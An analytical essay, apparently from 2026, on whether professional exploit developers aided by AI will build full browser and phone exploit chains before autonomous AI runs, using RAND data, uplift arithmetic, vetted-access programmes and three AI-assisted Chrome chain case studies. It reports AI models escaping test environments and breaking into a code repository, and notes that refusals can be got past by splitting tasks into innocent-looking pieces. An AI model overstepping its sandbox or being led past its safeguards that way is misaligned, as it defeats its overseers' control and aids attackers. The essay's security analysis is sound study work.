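# Professional exploit developers assisted by AI as the likelier first route to full exploit chains

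## What a full exploit chain is and who builds one

An exploit is a program or input that uses a software flaw to make a system do what its owner did not allow. Modern web browsers and phones have several barriers between the machine and anything a stranger can send to it, so an attacker usually has to join several exploits, each starting where the last one ended. A set of joined exploits that gets through all the barriers is called a full exploit chain, or full chain. A typical one starts when somebody opens a web page and ends with the attacker running programs on that person's computer.

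Few people can build a full exploit chain. AI might increase the supply of chains by making those people faster. Researchers call the difference between what people achieve with AI and what the same or comparable people achieve without it "uplift". AI models might also build chains in autonomous runs, in which a model is given a target and a goal and then works without human help until it stops. Which comes first depends a lot on what a chain has to get through and how the people who build chains spend their time.

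### The layers of a browser

Most of the public detail concerns Chromium, the open-source project that Google Chrome is built on. Its developers split the browser into processes, which are separate running programs that cannot freely access each other's memory. Chromium's *Multi-process Architecture* compares this to the way operating systems isolate applications so that a fault in one does not crash the others.

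An attack usually begins in the renderer, the process that handles web content. *Journey to Root, Episode I*, the security company Calif's 2026 account of attacking Chrome, explains that the renderer should have the fewest privileges of any process because it meets untrusted data first, so attackers will most likely take it over first. The renderer therefore runs in a sandbox, which confines it so that taking it over does not give control of the whole machine. Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* describes a further restriction that limits each renderer to a single web site.

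The renderer contains the script engine, which runs the JavaScript in web pages. Chrome's engine is V8, and its engineers have built a second, smaller sandbox around it. They assume that an attacker can already change any memory inside this inner sandbox because, according to V8's documentation, typical flaws in the engine allow this. They define a breach as harmful writing to memory outside it. In 2024 they stopped calling the inner sandbox experimental, but acknowledged in the announcement that it was not yet a strong boundary. It still adds a step for attackers. OffensiveCon's *The V8 Heap Sandbox* (2024), a set of conference slides, shows the typical Chrome chain with three parts: a flaw in the engine, a flaw in the inner sandbox and a flaw in the browser's main sandbox.

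A browser also runs helper processes with more privileges than the renderer. The most important here is the GPU process, which draws graphics for the whole browser. Chromium's *Why Graphics?* gives three reasons it appeals to attackers: web pages can reach many of its features directly, it handles complicated data in a programming language that makes memory mistakes easy, and it has to communicate with the operating system's graphics drivers, which limits how tightly it can be confined. The browser process sits above the helpers. It manages all the other processes, opens files and runs with the user's own privileges. The kernel, the core program of the operating system, runs beneath all of them and decides what each process may do. Firefox has much the same arrangement under other names. Mozilla's *Security/Sandbox/Process model* lists a trusted parent process, several kinds of content process,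 and separate processes for graphics, media and networking.

In general terms, then, a chain against Chrome has these stages:

- In the script engine, the attacker turns a flaw into a primitive, meaning a limited power such as reading or writing some of the memory.
- To leave the inner sandbox, the attacker turns that limited power into the ability to run code of their own choosing in the renderer.
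- To leave the renderer, the attacker uses a flaw in the browser process or the kernel, or takes a detour through a helper process and breaks out from there.

Operating systems randomize where programs keep things in memory, so a stage often needs an extra flaw that leaks information about those locations. Such a leak can look harmless by itself, but Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* rates leaks that could help a memory exploit as medium severity.

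*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes the exploit, which gains access, from the implant, which keeps that access and does something with it, such as copying files. The implant comes after the last stage of the chain and is not part of it.

Phones differ in two ways. Their operating systems put a sandbox around every application, so an attacker who controls the entire browser app still does not control the phone, and the chain usually has to continue into the kernel or another privileged part of the system. The attack can also start somewhere other than a web page. In 2023 Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates spyware, found an attack on the iPhone of an employee of a Washington civil society organisation. It arrived through iMessage, and the victim did not have to click on anything. Apple had built a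 special sandbox for incoming messages. Isosceles' *The WebP 0day* (2023) reconstructs the attack and suggests that the attackers avoided that sandbox by getting a different, unsandboxed process to handle their malicious image.

### What counts as a full chain

The exact definition is this: **a full chain is a set of exploits joined so that an attack passes every protective layer from first contact to control outside the application's sandbox.** For a phone, that includes the sandbox which the operating system puts around the app. The number of flaws does not matter. A single flaw in the browser process that a web page can reach directly would do the whole job, and Chromium gives such a flaw its top grade, critical, just as it does a chain of several flaws that ends in running code outside the sandbox. (The separate flaws in that chain get lower grades.)

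Three kinds of exploit are awkward for this definition.

An exploit that only runs the attacker's code in the renderer is not a full chain, though it may expose data from the site in question. Chromium rates code execution inside the sandbox as high severity, one step below critical. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, a 2026 post about finding flaws with an AI model made by Anthropic, explains that an attacker who exploits Firefox's script engine gets control of only a sandboxed content process tied to one site. Mozilla adds that in most cases one serious flaw is not enough to compromise the browser. A sandbox escape alone is not a full chain either. Many of the flaws Mozilla describes are sandbox escapes, and the reports on them assume that another flaw has already given the attacker control of the content process.

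An exploit that gets out of the renderer and into a helper process is harder to classify, because whether it counts as a full chain depends on the platform. Chromium's *Unsandboxed Processes by Platform* lists the GPU process as sandboxed on Windows and Mac but unsandboxed on Android and ordinary Linux. An attack that ends in the GPU process is therefore a full chain on a Linux desktop but not on Windows, nor on Android, where the phone's own app sandbox still confines the attacker. The list describes version 128 of the browser and will change as developers tighten the sandboxing. Severity grades can't be used to count full chains either, because Chromium grades each flaw by the least protected platform it affects. Practitioners use the term more loosely. Calif says the destination can be anywhere between the renderer and the kernel, depending on what the chain is for, and at least one chain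 that its builders called full in 2026 ended in a sandboxed GPU process.

Some applications run without a sandbox, such as a simple document viewer or a script engine that a researcher runs by itself for testing. A single exploit against one of these lets the attacker do everything the user can do. This is not a full chain, even though no protective layer is left to pass, because the definition presupposes a sandbox. The outcome may be just as bad for the victim, but as evidence that someone can build full chains, the exploit is about as strong as a renderer exploit.

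An entry in Pwnium, Google's 2012 contest for attacks on Chrome, shows why the second half of a chain deserves so much attention. According to an account Chromium later published, a contestant who went by Pinkie Pie used six flaws. The first got him into a plug-in process even more restricted than the renderer, and the second took him from there into the GPU process, where he could run his own code but was still in a sandbox. He needed the other four flaws to get out, two to pose as a trusted part of the browser and two to install a program of his own that ran outside the sandbox with the user's full privileges. A second contestant, Sergey Glazunov, used roughly ten flaws. Google blocked both attacks within 24 hours of seeing them.

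### What a professional team does

A professional exploit developer is someone paid to turn flaws into reliable exploits, whether or not they specialise in browsers or phones. Ablon and Bogart interviewed several of these developers and wrote what is still the fullest public description of their work, though it dates from before AI could help much.

Researchers start by finding flaws. They read code, or run automated tools that feed a program odd inputs until it crashes, and then trace each crash to its cause. Most crashes aren't useful. The people Ablon and Bogart spoke to estimated the useful share at anywhere from under 1 percent to 50 percent, with the highest figure coming from one researcher with a selective method. Once researchers can trigger a flaw on demand, they have a proof of concept, and people who hunt flaws for rewards often stop there.

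Once a flaw is found, the exploit developer works out what it lets an attacker do and what else an attack would need. This often means going back to look for more flaws. The team then builds the primitives, escapes the sandboxes and joins the stages. After that, it makes the exploit work on other versions of the product and clean up after itself.

Making a chain reliable is a large job because the success rates of its stages multiply. If three stages each work nine times out of ten, the whole chain works about 73 percent of the time. Some teams keep a grid of product versions and configurations and test each combination about a thousand times. Even that much testing may not be enough. The two slowest exploits in the RAND data took two years or more because of reliability problems, and one of them kept working in the laboratory but failing in the field. The work also continues after delivery.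 A new version of the target can break an exploit, so many developers check theirs at every release. When somebody else's exploit is discovered, they also have to find out whether it shared any primitives with their own.

Some researchers are better at finding flaws and others at exploiting them, so they often work in pairs. Many specialise in one platform or one type of flaw. Output varies widely between researchers. In Ablon and Bogart's chart of one group's researchers, three people account for 92 of about 200 exploits, and the most productive of them wrote only for Linux. Another team put its normal output at about four fully working exploits per researcher per year.

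### Who employs them, and what they have

Governments are the main customers. Some employ their own developers, and others buy from defence contractors and small specialist firms. Ablon and Bogart reported in 2017 that people in the trade believed about two dozen companies sold to the United States and its allies. Spyware companies sell governments a finished product that includes the chain. Citizen Lab attributed the 2023 iPhone attack to one such product, Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Independent researchers may sell their exploits to brokers, which resell them, mostly to governments. Others enter contests like Pwnium or report to bounty programmes, in which vendors pay for flaws in their own products. Researchers on Google's Project Zero team also build fully working exploits, to find out how serious a flaw is. Many of them came from government work or the firms that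 supply it.

Nobody knows how many people work at this level. Ablon and Bogart give a range of 300 to 3,000 for the top tier, but the experts they asked were counting different groups. One thought 300 worked for the United States and probably 1,500 existed worldwide. Another estimated 3,000 at American defence contractors alone, and similar numbers working for other countries. Most agreed that at least ten times as many people find flaws but go no further.

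The two groups differ in equipment, stocks of flaws and private methods as well as skill. A professional team has a laboratory with the right devices and software versions, and setting one up for a single product can easily take a month. It also has a stock of flaws. The valuable ones are zero-days, which the vendor does not know about or has not yet patched. N-days are flaws that the vendor has patched but that remain on systems nobody has updated. Teams keep flaws they cannot exploit yet and look at them again when the code changes, and one group estimated that half of its finished exploits had no customer yet. One researcher considered the patterns they used to recognise flaws one of their two most important pieces of intellectual property. A specialist who has primitives from earlier iPhone work can also exploit a new iPhone flaw faster than a newcomer can.

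Finally, a team needs buyers, who can be hard to find. Two of the groups that spoke to Ablon and Bogart had only three or four customers each. But those customers specify what they want, including the exact product and whether a crash is acceptable, so the team knows which exploits are worth finishing.

### How long it took before AI

The only good public data set on how long exploits take to develop and how long they last is now old. RAND got access to the records of a single group, identified by the pseudonym BUSBY, covering 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Ablon and Bogart could measure development time for 159 of them. The median was 22 days from discovering an exploitable flaw to having a fully working exploit. Nearly a third took a week or less, 71 percent took a month or less, and 10 percent took more than 90 days.

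That number excludes the time spent finding a flaw and judging it worth exploiting, and the developers interviewed said that the search generally takes longer than the exploitation. It measures calendar time, so it includes periods when nobody worked on the exploit. It also covers exploits of all kinds against the products of 64 vendors, most of which were nothing like a chain against a current browser.

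The exploits also lasted a long time. Ablon and Bogart estimated an average of 6.9 years between the group's discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure by somebody else, although a quarter did not make it past a year and a half. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the stock. A chain should be more fragile than that, since losing one link breaks it until the team finds a replacement. If the 5.7 percent applied to each flaw separately, a chain of three would have about a 16 percent chance of losing a link within a year, and a chain of six about 30 percent. That is only rough arithmetic, and browsers, whose makers release new code constantly, may well be worse for the attacker. (Not every seller minds. One team said it preferred its flaws to disappear after 18 months, so that it could sell new exploits.)

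*Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, a Lawfare commentary on the study, called the data set "small and potentially idiosyncratic", and Ablon and Bogart themselves warned against applying it to collections unlike BUSBY's.

No comparable data set exists for full chains. The closest evidence is a recollection from Calif, which wrote in 2026 that top offensive firms used to need six months to a year of roughly full-time work to get from the first discovery to a reliable exploit, for a chain that went through Chrome's renderer into its GPU process. Calif offered no records to support this and made the comparison to show how fast its own work with AI had been, so the figure deserves some caution. It is at least compatible with RAND's 22 days, which covered a single exploit and excluded the search for the flaw.

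## The argument that professionals with AI get there first

Companies such as NSO Group were selling full chains to governments before AI was much help in building them. The claim that professionals come first therefore can't be about full chains in general. It has to be about attributable chains. An attributable chain is a full chain that would not have existed, or not by that date, without AI. Stated exactly, the claim is that **the first attributable full chains come from professional exploit developers whom AI makes more productive, and that chains from autonomous runs, or from novices with AI, come later.**

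This definition favors professionals. If a team would have finished a chain in nine months and AI lets it finish in eight, the chain counts because it would not have existed at eight months without AI. A novice or an autonomous run has to produce the whole chain. Counting every small speed-up makes the claim nearly true by definition. The more interesting question is whether AI adds many chains through professionals before it adds many without them.

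"Professional" can also be read narrowly or broadly. If an experienced exploit developer who had never worked on browsers built a Chrome chain with AI's help, that would satisfy the claim as stated, but it would not show AI making an existing browser team faster.

### Three senses of "first"

The claim could be right in one of these senses and wrong in another:

- First demonstration: somebody shows that a chain built with AI works against a current product.
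- First use in a real attack: somebody uses such a chain on a victim.
- First regular supply: attackers get more chains, year after year, than they would have had without AI.

A demonstration is the easiest to put a date on, because it needs no customer and often happens in public. The claim is also most doubtful for demonstrations. In April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's then unreleased model had written a browser exploit that combined four flaws and escaped both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's. Whether this counts against the claim depends on how much the people running the model contributed, and they had long experience with this kind of exploit.

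First use in a real attack is much harder to date. Outsiders learn of an attack only when somebody detects it, and the flaws it exploited can stay out of public view for years. Even with a captured chain, investigators can tell little about how its makers wrote it, and they may never learn whether AI helped.

The regular supply of exploit chains matters most to potential victims, because a single extra chain changes little. One chain can't prove that AI has increased that supply. That would require comparing the number of chains produced each year with the number that would have been produced without AI, and the people who sell chains don't publish either figure.

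### Four premises

The argument for the claim has four premises:

- Models are much better at some stages of a chain than at others, and one failed stage ruins the chain.
- Experts can do what the model can't, and can tell when its results are false.
- Experts already have test devices, stored flaws and buyers.
- Experts get strong models earlier, or with fewer restrictions, through vetted-access programmes.

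Uneven models and expert judgement affect how a chain gets built, while equipment and access affect who ends up owning it. If an exploit firm with a full laboratory, loyal customers and the best model available started the model on Friday and collected a chain on Monday, the firm would have got there first, but its developers would have contributed nothing to the chain. AI would have replaced them rather than made them more productive. So equipment and access alone don't show that developers assisted by AI are the likelier first route to a full chain.

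### Models do some stages far better than others

Finding a flaw can be much easier than exploiting it. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash it could cause on a five-level scale. It produced 595 crashes at the lowest two levels and took full control of the program in ten cases. Many of the lesser crashes may be useless, so the ratio of these figures isn't a success rate. The model also found a memory flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but could not turn it into a working exploit.

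OpenAI's results are patchy in a different way. In August 2026, the company introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the model found two previously unknown flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that together let an attacker escape the engine's inner sandbox. The attacker would still have to escape the browser's main sandbox. OpenAI also reported a series of mobile operating system flaws that together give an untrusted app higher privileges, the kind of step that comes near the end of a phone exploit chain, but it did not report a full chain.

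This premise may soon stop being true. Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, wrote working exploits for flaws in Firefox's script engine twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it wrote 181. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has measured a similar improvement across security tasks in general. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the best models of 2023 at the level of an apprentice with less than a year's experience. By 2025, models had started to complete tasks that typically take a person with more than ten years' experience. The four-flaw browser exploit suggests that a model can sometimes help with every stage.

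An exploit chain doesn't have to include the stage a model is worst at. For example, a model that can't escape the renderer through the kernel might escape through a helper process.

I think the premise still holds today, because models find many more flaws than they exploit. But it supports the claim only if that gap lasts long enough for professionals to turn the flaws into full exploit chains.

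### A chain of five stages

Professionals with AI may complete a full chain before a model can do so alone, because the benefit of their help compounds across stages. Suppose a chain has five stages and a model working alone gets through each one with probability 0.6. Its chance of completing the chain is 0.6⁵, or 7.8 percent. If an expert working alongside it rescues half of its failures, the chance of success at each stage rises to 0.8, and the chance of completing the chain rises to 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. The expert makes completing the chain about 4.2 times as likely, although each stage improves by only a third.

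With a better model, the expert adds much less. If the model alone succeeds at each stage with probability 0.95, it completes 77 percent of chains. An expert who rescues half of the failures raises the probability at each stage to 0.975 and the share of chains completed to 88 percent, which is only 1.14 times as many as the model completes alone.

In general, if the model's chance at each stage is *p*, the expert raises it to (1 + *p*)/2, and the ratio for the whole chain is ((1 + *p*)/2*p*)⁵. Here are some values:

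| Model's chance at each stage | Whole chain, model alone | Whole chain, with expert | Ratio | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.2% | 11.6% | 48 | 11 |
| 0.60 | 7.8% | 32.8% | 4.2 | 25 |
| 0.80 | 32.8% | 59.0% | 1.8 | 26 |
| 0.95 | 77.4% | 88.1% | 1.14 | 11 |

The ratio is largest for weak models, but that is a bit misleading because a weak model leaves the expert to do most of the work, so few chains result. With a model that never succeeds, this expert completes 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent, of chains. The gain in percentage points is largest when the model's chance at each stage is about 0.73. So the expert's advantage is large only while models are good enough to do much of the work but still fail somewhere in most chains.

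The example assumes that the stages are independent and equally difficult, and neither is likely to be true.

An expert adds more when the stages are not equally difficult. Suppose a model completes each of four stages with probability 0.9 and the fifth with probability 0.1. Alone, it completes 6.6 percent of chains. An expert who ignores the four easy stages and fixes half of the model's failures at the hard one raises that to 36 percent, about five and a half times as many. This is the best case for pairing people with uneven models, because the expert spends time only where the model is weak.

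An expert multiplies the success rate by less if the stages aren't independent. Perhaps a model that can handle one stage of an unfamiliar product tends to handle the rest. In the extreme case, it completes either all five stages or none, so it completes 60 percent of chains by itself. If the expert also rescues either the whole failed chain or none of it, the success rate rises to 80 percent, only 1.33 times as high.

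The example also gives the model only one try at each stage. If it could make a second, independent attempt whenever it failed, its chance at each stage would rise from 0.6 to 0.84 and its chance of completing the whole chain to 42 percent, which is higher than its chance with the expert. Extra attempts require more computing rather than more staff, and the security researcher Sean Heelan expects computing budget to become the limit on exploit development. In practice, second attempts aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands something the first time will often misunderstand it again. The model also needs a way to tell that the first attempt failed.

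Experts can supervise only a limited number of attempts. If a model working alone succeeds at each stage with probability 0.6, a hundred attempts with an expert produce about 33 chains, and matching that takes about 420 unattended attempts. If the probability is 0.95, 114 unattended attempts match a hundred with an expert. For a regular supply of chains, the number of attempts may matter more than the success rate of each, because running another copy of a model is much easier than hiring another exploit developer.

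### What the expert can correct

The calculation assumes that an expert can turn half of a model's failures into successes. There is little direct evidence for anything like that, and much of it is testimony.

The chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security company that had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, told OpenAI that the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved in weeks of intermittent effort. This is encouraging for specialists who use AI, but it doesn't compare them with specialists who work without it, and OpenAI chose which customers to quote.

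An anonymous commenter on Calif's blog was more sceptical, comparing AI's exploits to those of the 1990s. When another reader warned against confusing absence of evidence with evidence of absence, the commenter agreed to check back. They described using AI in their own exploit development for reverse engineering, looking for variants of known flaws and keeping exploits working. But they still thought the idea of AI consistently producing full iOS or Chrome chains without human researchers "feels more like snake oil". An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but this one describes the division of labour behind the premise well, with AI doing much of the work and people handling the parts it can't.

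Experts' ability to recognise false results may also be a smaller advantage than it seems, because a computer can check many results, and memory errors are especially easy to confirm. When Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 Firefox flaws found by Opus 4.6, every one was real. They also hired security professionals to review reports from Mythos Preview. The reviewers matched the model's severity rating exactly in 89 percent of 198 cases and came within one level in 98 percent, which suggests that they had little to correct.

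But the reviewers saw reports that had already been triaged, and they judged how severe each flaw was, not whether it was worth months of work as part of a chain or why an exploit that works in the laboratory fails on somebody's phone. Those questions can't be answered with a simple crash test. I expect experts to keep their advantage longest there, though nobody in these sources has measured it.

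#### Does AI help novices more?

A more serious objection is that AI may help novices more than experts. Anthropic's own experience suggests this. Carlini and colleagues describe engineers with no formal security training who asked Mythos Preview to find a flaw overnight that would let an attacker run code remotely, and woke up to a complete, working exploit. In other cases, researchers built software around the model that let it turn flaws into exploits without human help. These cases complicate the claim for a different reason: the experts supplied their expertise once, when they built the software, rather than each time the model wrote an exploit.

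Two RAND studies provide data on this. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a randomised trial for AISI with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them could use AI models. Participants attempted three attack chains, which were series of hacking exercises, not full exploit chains against a browser. On the easiest chain, completion rates were 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for people with a technical background. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants who finished were 1.4 times faster. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, and almost everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI.

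In the follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to newer models that could run commands themselves. The models solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung. Technical people with eight hours and a 2025 chatbot had failed challenges that the newer models solved without a technical person's help.

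None of this tests professional exploit developers, the group the claim is about. The trial recruited novices and people with some technical knowledge, and its targets were passive systems with flaws for the participants to find. Someone who improves a lot from a low base can also still be far from building a full chain. An engineer's overnight exploit might be just as far from one, since running code remotely in an ordinary program doesn't require getting through a browser's layers of sandboxes.

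Still, the speed of the change counts against the claim. In the trial, AI made almost no difference on the hard challenges. A few months later, models solved them with almost no human help, so there was hardly any period when people with AI were clearly the best option for those tasks. The same may happen with full chains.

### Devices, stored flaws and buyers

An established team also has a laboratory, a stock of flaws and regular customers, all of which a newcomer with a strong model lacks. AI could make each of these more valuable, for example by finding a use for a flaw the team gave up on years ago.

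It might also make stored flaws much less valuable. A stock is an advantage when flaws are scarce, and they may not stay scarce. Carlini and colleagues searched the operating system OpenBSD with a thousand runs of Mythos Preview for under $20,000 and got several dozen findings. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, the successor to GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*, which relays the company's figures, the model helped to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The effort cost $1.2 million, according to TechCrunch's reporting as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. That works out at roughly $1,300 per flaw. (TechCrunch described the 948 as potential issues, though, which is weaker than working exploits, so I'd treat that price as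 a rough guide.)

Kernel flaws matter here because the kernel is often the last barrier in an exploit chain. If anyone with the right model can find new flaws for the price of a laptop, a stockpile of old ones isn't much of a head start. The stockpile may even shrink, since OpenAI reports the flaws it finds and developers then fix them.

Devices and customers are harder to replace. Linux and OpenBSD run on ordinary computers, but testing a phone chain requires the right handsets with the right software versions, which somebody has to buy and connect. A novice with a working chain would also need a buyer or a use for it. Having customers is therefore a reason to expect professionals to come first in real attacks and regular supply, but not in demonstrations, which need no buyer.

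### Who gets the strongest models

The companies that make the strongest models block many security requests by default and lift some of the blocks for people they have vetted. If exploit developers pass the vetting, they get a head start on everyone else.

#### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders access to general-purpose models with safeguards adapted to their work, such as reviewing code and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security and covers more offensive work. By late November 2026, OpenAI was listing exploit development and the validation of exploit chains among Red's intended uses.

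The difference between the tiers is large for exploit work. OpenAI measured how often its models complete advanced security requests, including requests to develop exploit chains. These are the figures it published in August:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

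On this measure, Blue is hardly better than no special access. But the figures measure how often a model answers, not how skilled it is. On a separate test of turning V8 flaws into full exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber in the standard setting, though the gap narrowed when both models had twice as many turns. A model that refuses 98 percent of one set of exploit requests can evidently do exploit work when the task is presented differently, so a high refusal rate may slow a determined user less than it appears to.

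Newer models have made Red more important. Axios reported in September that GPT-6 Astra would go first to organisations in Daybreak and reach paying ChatGPT users "in the coming days". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for security, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Daybreak organisations therefore got the model only days before paying users, but the head start on its hacking ability lasted longer. In late November, OpenAI's help pages still said that an organisation needed Red approval to get fewer refusals on Astra. GPT-6 Cyber required a further approval.

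#### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic initially gave access to a much smaller group. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), in April it gave Mythos Preview to launch partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws. It added about 150 organisations in June. Anthropic did not expect the lead to last, predicting in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

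Its broader scheme is the Cyber Verification Program, which since October 2026 has had three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out what each allows:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Default limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | None for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised testing, offensive tools, exploit development | Organisations | 75 |
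| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations, each reviewed with the US government | 25 |

A testing firm that wants Red Team Access must show evidence such as a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Members of Project Glasswing move to Specialized Access.

#### Do offensive firms get in?

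Some professionals who attack systems with the owner's permission can use Claude for exploitation work that it restricts by default. Anthropic's Red Team Access is meant for penetration testers and in-house red teams, who attack their clients' or their own systems to find weaknesses. Ridge Security (2026), a company that sells automated security testing, announced that Anthropic had accepted it into the program in May, giving its researchers this access.

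Firms that sell exploits to governments may struggle to qualify for the AI companies' access programmes. Anthropic describes its programme as built for defence and is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI allows testing only on systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test, but a government that buys a phone exploit chain usually wants to use it on the phones of people who have given no such permission. Independent researchers who sell to brokers cannot apply as individuals to either company for the tier that covers exploit development.

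The access rules leave grey areas. Anthropic is cautious about military customers but doesn't ban them. A contractor that does both authorised testing and exploit sales might get access because of its testing, though using the model for exploit sales would break the rules. Governments may also have their own arrangements. Anthropic said in April that it had been discussing Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

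An exploit seller might not want access on these terms anyway. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, and Daybreak doesn't include an exemption from data retention. A firm whose main asset is a set of secret software flaws would leave records of them with an American AI company.

Vetted access mostly helps professionals who report flaws, such as those at browser makers and testing firms, and does little for the exploit trade. It makes these professionals more likely to produce the first demonstrations of full exploit chains, but it doesn't make them a source of chains for attackers, who lose the use of any flaw that is reported.

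Firms outside these programmes can coax restricted models into helping, or use open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify to remove the safeguards. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reports that many defenders have run into high refusal rates. Some researchers complain that limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers with modified open-weight models, according to The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch. If they're right, vetting leaves some professionals who follow the rules with less help from AI than attackers get, the reverse of what the argument assumes.

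Getting around safeguards takes some skill too. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-ups. A professional who can break a task into innocent-looking pieces probably does better than a novice. This would give experts an advantage in access after all, because of their skill rather than anyone's approval.

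### Who official assessments expect to gain most

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the country's signals intelligence agency, came closest to making this argument officially. In its May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the NCSC judged AI-assisted research into flaws and exploits highly likely to be the most significant development in the field. It expected the benefit for zero-days to go to skilled groups that can adapt models or build their own. It thought that, in the near term, only highly capable states would have the money, training data and expertise to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations.

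The NCSC also thought it almost certain that companies selling hacking products would adopt AI. It expected novices to improve too, but from a low base and mainly in opportunistic information gathering and disruption. In its previous assessment, from January 2024, it had also expected AI to make it easier for novices and hackers for hire to gain access and gather information, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC*. This fits the claim quite well, because AI may help novices more with easy tasks and experts more with hard ones, such as building a full chain.

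The NCSC thought that advanced attacks automated from start to finish were unlikely by 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. But it made this forecast almost a year before Mythos Preview, and warned in the same assessment that technical surprise was likely. It also gave judgements rather than data, partly because it relies on classified intelligence.

The second International AI Safety Report (2026), written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is more cautious about who gains. In February it reported strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored attackers were using AI, but left open whether this had made attacks larger or more severe overall. It included evidence for both sides of the argument about skill. Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world's biggest AI risk review* highlights a competition in which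 an AI agent found 77 percent of the flaws in real software and placed in the top 5 percent of more than 400 teams. It also mentions underground markets where people with little skill can buy ready-made AI tools.

The report also stated that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish, as quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. That was out of date within months. Over the summer, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environments and broke into part of a major online AI code repository, as The Vanguard USA describes from CyberScoop's reporting. The models attacked an online service rather than chaining exploits through a browser or phone, but the incident does weaken the NCSC's expectation that skilled people would have to stay involved, and the claim depends on that part of the forecast most.

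## Browser exploit chains built by people and AI together in 2026

In 2026, three security companies used AI to attack Chrome and published how they divided the work. The earliest account, Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit*, appeared in April. Calif worked on its chain from March to June. In *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, Dolan-Gavitt (2026) describes a chain that his company, XBOW, built in August. Skilled people directed the models in all three cases, so these cases are the most direct evidence on whether professionals with AI will be the first to build full exploit chains.

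| | Hacktron | Calif | XBOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | One week | Three months | Six days |
| People | One researcher, about 20 hours | Three people, part-time | One main researcher |
| Experience | Had exploited the same app in 2022 | Experienced team, but the finder of the flaws was new to browsers | The company had built one Chrome chain before |
| Target | Chrome 138, the version inside Discord | V8 version 14.6, Windows 11 | Chrome Beta on Windows |
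| Flaws | Two, already public | Five, new | Three, new |
| Models | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini, Claude, Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Model cost | $2,283 | Not given | About $40,000 |
| End point | An app window with no sandbox | GPU process | Outside Chrome's sandbox |
| Outside check | None reported | Google paid for the flaws | Google confirmed the flaws and paid its full-chain reward |
| Earnings | None reported | $117,000 | $250,000 |

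### Hacktron and an outdated Chrome

Many desktop apps contain their own copy of Chromium, and their makers often update it weeks or months after Google updates Chrome. Until then, flaws that Google has already fixed remain in the apps. Mohan Pedhapati, Hacktron's researcher, had presented research on this problem with his colleagues in 2022, including a working exploit against the chat app Discord. In April 2026, Discord still contained Chrome 138, nine major versions behind.

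Claude first had to find an already patched flaw that it could exploit, which took most of the computing. Over 22 sessions, it tried 27 approaches that failed. Once it had a working exploit for one flaw, Pedhapati chose a second, publicly disclosed flaw to escape the script engine's inner sandbox. He says he never explained the engine to the model or used a debugger himself. He spent his 20 hours noticing when Claude was stuck, ending hopeless sessions and suggesting better targets.

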